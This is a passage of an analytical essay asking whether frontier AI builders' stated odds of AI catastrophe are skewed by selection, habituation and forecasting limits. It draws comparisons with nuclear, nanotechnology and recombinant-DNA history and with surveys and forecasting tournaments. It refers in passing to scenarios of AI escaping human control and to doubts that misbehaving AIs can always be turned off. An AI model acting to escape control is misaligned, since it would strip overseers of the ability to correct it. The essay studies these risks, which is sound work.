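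Even these hand-picked interviewees gave odds that differ by a factor of nine (1 to 1 versus 1 to 9), and at least one wouldn't commit to an estimate. They agreed that their concern was sincere. But Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to distrust her because the laboratory pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

Official representatives are more careful with numbers. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Coxon called it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and said that this could end in extinction. Asked to quantify the risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none was acceptable, according to The Indian Express. Public estimates therefore come disproportionately from people who want to give a number.

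### The employees' letter

Far more employees, eventually over 1,300, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter on slowing AI development. The letter described "a real risk" of AI capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems.

The number of signatures does not show what share of staff is worried. Even if all 1,300 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a quarter of the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September, and they also came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. If these companies' relevant workforce were 20,000 (an invented figure, since the total depends on which Google and Meta employees one counts), the signatories would be 6.5 per cent of it.

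A signature is also an ambiguous sign of worry. The letter's only request is that the US government help create the option of slowing down, and someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent could reasonably want that option. Signing also didn't take much courage at Anthropic, where several founders signed, including Amodei, the chief executive. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed as well. When a company's leaders have signed, a junior employee might sign to agree with the boss.

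The missing signatures are just as ambiguous, because an employee might not sign whether they were calm or were frightened and thought the letter too weak. Irving, for instance, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem, and that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down", The Jerusalem Post reports.

### From the speakers to the workforce

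Suppose that 10 per cent of a company's staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent and the other 90 per cent put it at 3 per cent. The company's average is

0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.2 per cent,

and its median employee says 3. A company of 5,300 people would contain 530 who hold the 25 per cent view, which is enough to supply every resignation letter, interview and anonymous quotation mentioned so far many times over.

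The figures an outsider hears depend on which employees speak publicly. If worried employees are ten times as likely as calm ones to do so, they make up 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent, of the speakers. The average figure among the speakers is then 14.6 per cent, nearly three times the company's true average. Multiplying the odds of the speakers' average by a correction factor k of about one third converts it to the staff average. This correction does not depend on whether any builder is biased.

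A company with this mixture of views can employ some of the people most worried about AI and still be less worried on average than the field it hires from. In AI Impacts' survey of published researchers, the mean answer to the extinction question was 18 per cent. For our imaginary company to match that, about 68 per cent of its staff would have to hold the 25 per cent view. Response bias may have inflated the survey's figure, and the 3 per cent we invented for the calm majority may be too low, so the comparison doesn't show that frontier AI builders are less worried than the field, only that quotations can't establish that they are more worried.

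### Who leaves

Worried people may also leave sooner, which would undo some of the selection at hiring. Suppose that the company in the example has 1,000 staff and hires nobody, and that 30 per cent of the worried employees and 10 per cent of the calm ones leave each year. After three years, 34 of the 100 worried employees and 656 of the 900 calm ones remain. The worried share has fallen from 10 to 5 per cent, and the average estimate from 5.2 to 4.1 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

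It is unclear whether departures follow this pattern. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* lists Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, and Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic and left in 2026 warning that "the world is in peril". It also lists Alex Turner, who left DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon, but he objected to military drones, so his departure isn't evidence about fear of extinction. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports several more safety resignations in the months before Coxon's. Journalists don't report on engineers who have no views about extinction and leave to start software companies, so we can't compare the two groups.

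Some of those who left went to another AI company. Leike signed the letter as an Anthropic employee, and Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he gave up on both. Moves like these would raise the share of worried staff at the company with the better reputation for safety and lower it at its rivals, without changing the industry's average. That fits Coxon's contrast between the two workforces, and it means a correction suited to Anthropic might be wrong for OpenAI or Meta.

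People who stay work at companies that are less receptive to worry than one might expect. Palisade's interviewees said that the companies celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution, according to The Jerusalem Post. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said that the organisation had become more siloed and that it was getting harder to shape the technology's direction. These conditions can discourage employees without making them less afraid of AI.

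### Believing that building helps

Most people who fear AI don't work at an AI company. Those who do have usually found a reason to think that working there helps, or at least does no harm, often based on a belief about control.

Punto Informatico quotes Nanda as saying that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, and that the companies won't stop building these systems just because he goes. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in the published interviews, left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, according to SMARTmania. Both men are worried, but they disagree about what can keep the danger in check. Paul Christiano's choice resembles Nanda's. Axios reports that he joined OpenAI's board while saying he expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment.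 According to Ghaffary, he also doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

NDTV lists three reasons insiders give for building AI despite the danger. Some think the benefits outweigh the risk, which is a matter of risk acceptance. Some say nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. Others fear that a less responsible rival will get there first. The last two reasons rest on claims about how to reduce the danger, and those claims may be wrong even if the insiders have estimated the danger correctly.

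Among people who are equally afraid of AI, then, those who join are the ones who perceive more control over the risk. Suppose 100 people all think that a world with careful companies at the front has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Fifty of them believe the chance would be 30 per cent without such companies, so they apply for jobs. The other fifty believe that one more careful company only speeds up the race, so they stay away. A survey of perceived risk would show no difference between insiders and outsiders, with both groups at 20 per cent. Yet the insiders would all believe that their work lowers the risk by ten percentage points, because anyone who doubted it had not applied.

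If insiders are mistaken in believing that joining would help, their own logic implies that the risk is nearer 30 per cent than 20. The odds at 30 per cent are about 1.7 times the odds at 20. Correcting for the fact that some people joined because they were frightened would lower their estimates, while correcting for why they thought joining would help would raise them again. The size of neither correction has been measured.

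People already working at AI companies also disagree about whether AI can be controlled. Some of Mills's sources think researchers can still find a way to control the most advanced models, while others are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new ones. According to Wright, some researchers reportedly believe that humanity will always be able to outsmart and control its AI systems, however powerful they become. If the doubters resign and the confident ones stay, perceived control at the companies will gradually rise.

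### The unilateralist's curse

The same selection affects who starts an AI company in the first place. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) analysed situations of this kind, in which any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. All of them care only about the common good, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would be good. If each person follows their own estimate, somebody will act more often than is best, because the most optimistic person can act alone.

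Suppose that founding another AI company would in truth make the world worse, and call its value −1. Each group of would-be founders estimates that value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out above zero. A single group makes this mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With five groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

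1 − 0.84^5, or about 58 per cent,

and with ten groups it is about 82 per cent. None of the groups is greedy or careless, and their estimates are right on average. The one that acts is the one with the largest error in the optimistic direction.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. Members of the group can share their evidence before anyone acts. Each member can consider that their own decision matters only if everyone else has declined to act, which is a reason to suspect that they are too optimistic. Or members can defer to the group's judgment, for example by voting.

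The fit with AI is imperfect. The founders knew one another and read the same books, so their estimates were not independent, and five groups with the same errors provide less evidence than five independent groups would. The value of starting another company also changes once one exists. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that, if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google, DeepMind's owner, to do it first. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders later distrusted OpenAI, and both groups could argue with some justification that the race had already started.

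Nanda makes a similar argument for staying, that DeepMind will not stop if he leaves. He is right, but if 500 researchers reason the same way, they all stay, even though losing all 500 might well change DeepMind.

Physicists met a version of the unilateralist's curse in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible and asked colleagues in several countries to keep their fission results secret. Any one laboratory could defeat the plan by publishing, and in April Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did. Within days two physicists in Hamburg had written to the German War Office about nuclear explosives. Joliot disagreed with Szilard about whether secrecy was worthwhile or would work, and wasn't trying to help Germany, but his decision to publish settled the matter for everyone.

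### The Manhattan Project

The contrast between worried AI builders and calm nuclear ones is weaker if we look at the people who built the first nuclear weapons. Some signatories of the 2026 letter compared AI to nuclear technology themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, like splitting the atom, holds both immense benefit and immense risk.

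Many physicists on the American bomb project, particularly refugees from Europe, joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, disliked the idea of using science to make such a weapon, but he persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He went to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, in early 1944.

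By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had no prospect of building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and went home to Britain. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, an essay he wrote four decades later, he recalled asking the other scientists why they stayed. Most often they cited scientific curiosity, the wish to find out whether the calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

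Rotblat's recollections may flatter him, but they fit the fact that almost nobody left the Manhattan Project. The physicists had joined because of a danger, and when that danger disappeared they had other reasons to continue. We therefore can't infer what AI builders believe now from why they joined, even when they describe their original motives truthfully.

Some scientists who stayed on the project still opposed using the bomb in a surprise attack. In June 1945 a committee at its Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, warned the government that such an attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the weapon to the world in a desert or on a barren island instead. Days later, four of the project's most senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative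 to direct military use. If Marks is right that worry rises with seniority at AI companies, the 1945 example does not fit that pattern, although the four men were advising on whether to use the bomb, not rating its danger.

In July Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, asked 150 of its scientists what the United States should do with the bomb.

| What to do with the new weapons | Scientists | Share |
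|---|---|---|
| Use them in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate them in the United States to Japanese representatives, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate them publicly but make no military use of them | 16 | 11% |
| Keep them as secret as possible and not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

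About 85 per cent of the Chicago scientists polled wanted something short of immediate full use. The most popular answer is hard to interpret, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a remote base or bombing a city. Chicago was also unusual because its main work was nearly finished by then, so its scientists had more time to think about the consequences than those at Los Alamos, who were still assembling the weapon.

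The same month, Szilard collected 70 signatures at Chicago for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. In the poll, 127 scientists wanted a demonstration first or no military use at all. The petition and the poll covered different questions, and some people probably objected to Szilard or his wording, but it seems that fewer people signed the petition than shared its general outlook. For similar reasons, the signatures on the 2026 letter could understate concern at AI companies, while resignations and interviews could overstate it. Daniels avoided both problems by asking everyone he could reach one short question.

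AI is therefore not the first hazardous technology whose builders joined because they were afraid. The older surveys don't show how such people rate danger, because their respondents were specialists who entered established industries decades later and worked on power stations and chemicals, not weapons. An AI company that grows more than fivefold in under two years may be shifting from a workforce that joined out of fear to one made up of specialists entering an established industry.

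The physicists, however, mainly feared another country's bomb, and a person can fear an enemy's weapon while feeling quite safe with their own. Hubinger and Nanda fear the technology their own employers are developing. Coxon reports that other builders fear a careless rival most, and these builders are closer to the physicists of 1944. Rotblat could check his reason for staying against intelligence about Germany, and he changed his mind when the news came. It is hard to say what the equivalent news would be for an AI builder who stays because a rival might be less responsible, since some rival will nearly always seem less careful.

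## Hazards that are predicted but have not occurred

Builders who fear extinction by AI can't test their fear the way Rotblat tested his, because the systems that worry them don't exist yet. Their fear is based on arguments about future AI and the behaviour of weaker models.

### What the older fields could measure

Toxicologists get dose–response data by giving groups of animals different amounts of a chemical and counting how many fall ill at each amount. They then extend the curve down to the doses people encounter. They argue about this last step, but it starts from observed tumours.

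Reactor meltdowns are rare, so engineers calculate their probability from the failure rates of parts, which fail often enough to count. If a cooling pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and so does its backup, both will fail together once in 10,000, provided the failures are independent, as they would not be if a flood disabled both pumps. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined many such rates and put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Meltdowns were therefore partly a predicted hazard too, but the engineers had measured failure rates for the parts.

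People who estimate the chance of extinction by AI also multiply steps, but they have to guess most of the numbers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that companies build AI far more capable than people, a 40 per cent chance that it then escapes control, and a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies as a result. Their estimate is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 per cent.

Someone else who puts the three probabilities at 20, 10 and 10 per cent gets 0.2 per cent. The two estimates differ fifty-fold, and no existing data would show which is closer. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that there is, fortunately, little evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts often fall back on their best guesses.

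AI researchers disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks) is inevitable. In the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51 per cent agreed that it is and 24 per cent disagreed. About 5 per cent of those who thought it inevitable named extinction or control of AI as their greatest worry, against 1 per cent of those who didn't. The second group worried more about hype (10 per cent against 2 per cent). Researchers' worries about extinction therefore depend partly on what they expect AI to become.

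### What this does to the expert–public gap

People usually defend calm experts by saying that they know better than the public. Toxicologists could say this because they had data on small doses of carcinogens, whose effects the public had misunderstood. An engineer at an AI company knows far more than the public about how models work and how fast they are improving. That knowledge helps her with the first step of the calculation and perhaps some of the second, but she has never observed the third.

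It is also harder to prove that experts are biased, because there is no measured risk of extinction to compare their estimates against. Premise 2 of the argument for raising the builders' estimates, that part of the gap is error or bias, therefore has no direct support here.

Critics could still check whether AI builders judge evidence by uneven standards. When an animal test found cancer, industry toxicologists lost more confidence in such tests than other toxicologists did, which is suspicious whatever the true risk. Researchers could ask AI builders to judge the design of a safety experiment, telling half of them that the result made their employer's model look dangerous and the other half that it made the model look safe. If the first group found more faults, that would be evidence of a bias towards seeing low risk, but it would not show how far to raise their risk estimates, such as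 whether 10 per cent should become 12 or 40.

### Whether forecasters know anything special

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that forecasters of extinction by AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. They republished the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding a preface in which they call current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

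They consider how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic. She could count similar past cases, but they think the usual candidates, such as extinct animals and the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. She could also calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to the frequency of huge ones. Astronomers can do this because size and frequency follow a regular pattern, but AI risk depends on technology and governments, which follow no such pattern.

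A forecaster's last option is to point to her record on other questions. To show why this fails, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly. The other never reports less than 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If they forecast separate sets of events, the exact forecaster would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be reliably ahead on the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy.

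The trillion is so large mostly because of luck on ordinary questions. If both forecasters answered the same questions, much of that luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. Testing people on rare events is therefore laborious but possible. The results still might not carry over to forecasts of extinction, which nobody can score.

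Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, though they accept that nobody can know for sure. They think that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment to AI safety. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* they add that few people had considered whether the builders' warnings might be sincere but wrong.

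The most direct reply is *A case for nuanced risk assessment* by Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus. She argues that everyone who discusses the danger is already forecasting, and that numbers make the forecasts clearer than words like "negligible". She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in a million, and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1 per cent. After such an attack, this person would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to 1 in 1,000.

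Those three numbers can't all be right, because a 1 per cent chance of ending up at 1 in 1,000 is already a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times what the person started with. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it supports her case, because a person who had only called the risk negligible would not have noticed the contradiction.

Hickman also defends forecasting where there is no obvious reference class. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still predicting it would not. Russia invaded on 24 February. But this is one success, and countries have invaded each other many times before.

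Her best argument for trusting some people more than others is that we can already see who predicts AI's progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that milestones in AI can be forecast. Builders probably do have special knowledge of the speed of progress, since they see models before anyone else. The main point still in dispute is whether being right about progress makes them right about extinction. If it doesn't, low estimates of extinction risk are guesses too, including a confident estimate of nearly zero.

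### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether specialists and skilled forecasters would agree if they had time to argue. It ran from June to October. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports 169 participants, who were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers paid participants for persuading others.

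The table gives median estimates for events before 2100. The first two rows come from the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the third from Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Event | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI specialists only) | 3% | 0.38% |

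The AI specialists were more worried than the well-informed non-specialists, the reverse of the usual pattern for nuclear power. They put the odds of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. If the superforecasters were right and Hubinger's estimate is inflated by the same factor, the understatement factor k is about 1/8 and his 10 per cent becomes 1.4 per cent.

Both conditions are open to doubt. If Narayanan and Kapoor trusted either the superforecasters or the specialists, it would be the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have beaten domain experts in earlier research. But that research mostly tested forecasts about geopolitics a few years ahead. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is a poor guide to what they would say now.

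Four months of discussion barely changed the views of either the worried or the calm participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect events to prove them wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried the others were. The lack of extreme short-range forecasts weakens Hickman's argument, because if worried and calm people give similar short-range forecasts, checking those forecasts won't show who is right about extinction.

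*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the organisers tried again in 2023 with 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. Hickman attributes much of the disagreement to fundamental differences in worldview.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters and helped to organise the tournament, has since joined a project in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that we can observe smaller losses and might learn something from them about larger risks, as we do from small asteroid impacts. The AI systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. The comparison with asteroids holds only if small and large disasters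 have the same cause. A billion-pound fraud committed with AI, for example, would be of little use in estimating the chance that AI escapes human control.

### People who study a hazard and people who produce it

The tournament's specialists don't match AI builders well, because many of them study dangers and the published summaries don't show how many build AI. People who study a predicted hazard are also more self-selected than toxicologists. Chemical companies must test their products whether or not anyone is worried, so toxicology also attracts people who aren't worried. Hardly anyone has to study extinction by AI, and those who choose to usually found it plausible already.

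Nanotechnology, which uses materials a few billionths of a metre across, is a useful precedent because surveys covered both kinds of specialist while most of the feared harm was still hypothetical. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 1,015 American adults and 363 leading nanotechnology scientists and engineers identically worded questions about seven possible risks. The scientists were more concerned than the public about pollution and new health problems, and less concerned about loss of privacy, loss of jobs, an arms race, use by terrorists, and self-replicating robots.

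The robots are the hazard most similar to losing control of AI, and the people who worked on the technology feared them less than the public did. They worried more than the public about the two hazards that other scientists were already discussing. Scheufele and colleagues link this greater worry to a debate among scientists and policymakers over the lack of safety research, which the public had hardly noticed. By analogy, we would expect AI builders to worry more than the public where they have seen early signs of trouble, and less where the danger is purely speculative. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about whether loss of control has shown early signs or is still speculation.

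In *Scientists versus Regulators*, Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014) surveyed 404 experts in the United States and Canada in 2010. They separated those who developed nanomaterials from those who studied their safety and those who regulated them.

| Answer about nanotechnology | Developers | Safety scientists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits somewhat or greatly outweigh risks | 81% | 66% | 58% |
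| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Don't know or not sure | 11% | 16% | 23% |

Developers also gave the lowest average risk rating in all 14 situations that the survey described, and regulators gave the highest. The differences were small and many could be due to chance, but the order was consistent. More than 80 per cent of the developers worked in universities, so working for a company can't explain much of their low ratings.

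Beaudrie and colleagues found that a person's role by itself accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in risk ratings, and that it no longer mattered once they allowed for sex and field of study. Men made up 89 per cent of the developers and 60 per cent of the safety scientists, and most developers were physical scientists.

Perceived novelty mattered more. Experts who thought the risks were new, poorly understood and hard to assess with existing methods gave higher ratings, even among people with the same role, sex and field. Adding perceived novelty to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 8 to 17 per cent. Thinking that the benefits were new made no difference. It is unclear from the survey whether seeing the risks as new made people worry or whether worried people were readier to call the risks new.

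The nanotechnology results suggest that AI developers will be somewhat calmer than AI safety researchers, and that people who think AI poses a new kind of danger will be more worried whatever their role. Hubinger, who thinks there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, fits the second prediction. But the gap between roles appears to be much wider in AI. On a five-point scale, nanotechnology developers and safety scientists differed by about 0.4 points in their views of benefits and risks. In Field's small survey, industry researchers and AI safety researchers differed by 2 points over whether people overstate catastrophic risks. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

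### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues expected to find a pattern among AI researchers that Donald MacKenzie had described in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a book on nuclear missile guidance. MacKenzie compared how certain different groups were that the missiles would hit their targets. The engineers who produced the knowledge had some doubts because they knew what the tests had left out. Officials who were committed to the missiles but had not done the technical work had very few doubts. People who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival weapon, such as the bomber, had the most. The dip in uncertainty among people at a middle distance from the engineering is called the "certainty trough".

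The London survey can't test this, because it did not measure how certain people were at different distances from the technology.

The nanotechnology survey comes closer. On the question of what nanomaterials do to health, safety scientists produce the knowledge, and 16 per cent of them answered "don't know". Developers, who are one step away from that work and committed to the technology, gave this answer less often (11 per cent), and regulators gave it more often (23 per cent). This is the pattern MacKenzie described, although the difference between 16 and 11 per cent could easily be chance.

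AI does not seem to fit MacKenzie's curve. Safety researchers are closest to the knowledge of whether people can control an advanced system, so the curve predicts that they would be less certain than developers, who are slightly further from it. In Field's survey, however, safety researchers disagreed more strongly than any other group that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while industry researchers were close to neutral on average. This is a weak test, because the survey included few safety researchers and the industry average might hide a split between two confident camps.

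Even if MacKenzie's work applied perfectly to AI, we could not use it to tell whether anyone's estimate of the risk was too high or too low. An engineer who is unsure about a technology may think it safer or more dangerous than her manager does. At most, the work is a reason to discount the confidence of people one step away from building AI, such as AI companies' executives, investors and large customers.

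### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, molecular biologists predicted a hazard from their own work, and they eventually got evidence about it. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment.

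In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off certain recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the hazards better. Several of the signatories did this work themselves, and nobody had fallen ill from it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to a rough estimate of the danger, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on this approach in 1976. The scientists had raised the alarm before the public did. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research in the city for several months that summer, two years after the letter.

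The biologists then tested some of the hazards they feared. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. As results like this accumulated and laboratories reported no illnesses from the work, the National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules in stages, starting in 1978. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the restrictions were unnecessary.

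Berg and his colleagues hadn't entered biology because they feared it, yet they were the first to raise the alarm. AI builders' high risk estimates could likewise come from working on something new, even if worried people were no more likely than others to enter the field. Going by the same history, we would expect the estimates to fall if years pass without disaster.

A fall in AI builders' fear would be harder to interpret than the fall among biologists was. Some biologists stood to gain from looser rules (Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976), but they could also cite experiments. A bacterium carrying a particular gene will behave much the same next year, so each safe year is evidence about the next. AI companies replace their models with more capable ones every few months, and the builders fear models that don't exist yet. Several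 safe years with today's models could make builders calmer without providing much evidence about the ones they fear.

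## Accidents, near misses and habituation

People who think AI builders differ from nuclear workers often point out that AI is young and has little accident history, so its builders have had nothing to get used to.

That argument has habituation backwards, because people habituate to a danger when exposure to it causes no harm. A clean record makes them calmer, and an accident interrupts the process. Until 2026 AI companies had a nearly clean record. An engineer who had spent five years training ever larger models without a catastrophe had the kind of experience that makes people relax.

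Builders had also seen earlier warnings pass without clear harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had accused OpenAI of hype, and anyone who agreed with them had a reason to discount the next warning.

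However, the episode didn't habituate everyone. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were both senior at OpenAI at the time, went on to help found Anthropic and still warn about AI. Machine-written spam also became common once better models arrived, so the alarm was early, and it is a mistake to conclude that it was unfounded because nothing happened in 2019.

### How much a clean record is worth

Growing calmer isn't always a mistake, because safe years are evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a reactor design melts down once in 100 years of operation or once in 10,000. If reactors of that design then run for 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, the bad design had only a 5 per cent chance of producing that record (0.99^300) and the good one had a 97 per cent chance. The engineer should now put the chance that the design is bad at about

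0.05 / (0.05 + 0.97) = 5 per cent,

down from 50.

The calculation works because the reactor in year 300 is the same kind of machine as the reactor in year 1. Suppose a builder thinks people are equally likely to keep or lose control of AI far more capable than themselves. If today's models are too weak to escape control in either case, the builder should expect a clean record whichever is true. Ten safe years should then leave the builder's estimate at 50 per cent, although the builder may well feel reassured.

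Safe years do give builders some reason to be calmer, though. Companies train successive models in similar ways, so if control gets harder as models improve, we would expect some trouble along the way. A builder might start out thinking the worried view is 50 per cent likely to be right. If that view implied a 50 per cent chance of visible trouble by now and the calm view implied none, a clean record should lower the builder's estimate to 33 per cent. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how much trouble worried people expected from weaker models, and many expected little.

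### Three Mile Island

In 1975, before US commercial reactors had had a major accident, the Reactor Safety Study estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance of meltdown per reactor per year. A review group set up by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's regulator, concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, though the group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

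On 28 March, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. US commercial reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by then. If the study was right, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2 per cent, compared with about 36 per cent at a rate of 1 in 1,000 reactor-years. One accident can't establish the true rate, but this one was about 16 times as likely at the higher rate.

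A near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio preceded the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water by mistake. They noticed the mistake in time, and the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power. An engineer at the manufacturer asked for clearer instructions to operators, but none reached Three Mile Island, where the reactor was at 97 per cent when the accident began. The people who were reassured by the outcome at Davis-Besse had the information they needed to prevent the accident. A weaker AI model is like the low-power reactor, because a fault that does little damage in it could do much more in a stronger model.

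The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island described, in effect, habituation across an industry. It thought that years without injury to the public had turned the belief that nuclear plants were safe into a conviction, and that this was why people had not taken steps that could have prevented the accident.

*Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* surveyed 428 employees of a plant that had not had an accident of its own. They judged a serious nuclear accident less likely than the general public did. Employees who thought an accident more likely were also less committed to their employer. If they resign sooner, departures alone could make a plant's workforce calmer.

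For the commission's *Technical Staff Analysis Report on Behavioral Effects*, Dohrenwend, Dohrenwend and colleagues (1979) interviewed 305 workers from Three Mile Island and 258 from Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant about 40 miles away. The interviews took place five to six months after the accident.

| Answer | Three Mile Island | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that work threatened their health (1 = low, 2 = uncertain, 3 = high) | 1.59 | 1.32 |
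| Extremely upset at some time during the crisis | 28% | 17% |
| Extremely upset at some time around the interview | 16% | 13% |
| Employer keeps them fully informed of the job's risks | 73% | 85% |

Even workers at the damaged plant averaged below the "uncertain" point. The Peach Bottom workers had followed the same news, so the comparison probably understates how much the accident affected nuclear workers generally. It also concerns the workers' own health, and a person can feel safe at work while coming to think that a meltdown elsewhere is more likely.

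Kasl, Chisholm and Eskenazi (1981) found in *The impact of the accident at the Three Mile Island* that over 40 per cent of the plant's workers had wanted to leave the area but stayed because of their work. Anyone judging the workers' fear by their attendance would have underestimated it.

The distress did not last. *The longitudinal mental health impact of Fukushima nuclear disaster exposures* notes that later studies of Three Mile Island workers found no difference between them and comparison workers. In *Correlates of mental health in nuclear and coal-fired power plant workers* (1983), workers at two coal-fired plants had somewhat more symptoms than nuclear workers. These studies measured mental health, so they can't show whether the workers' view of reactors also returned to what it was before the accident.

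### Engineers before and after Fukushima

Japan has better data, because surveys of its nuclear specialists had been running for years when a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Asahi Shimbun's *Atomic engineers feel less confident about nuke safety* reports on questionnaires sent to 1,400 of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's about 7,000 members, chosen at random. The 2011 survey ended only weeks before the accident.

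| Answer | Early 2011 | Early 2012 |
|---|---|---|
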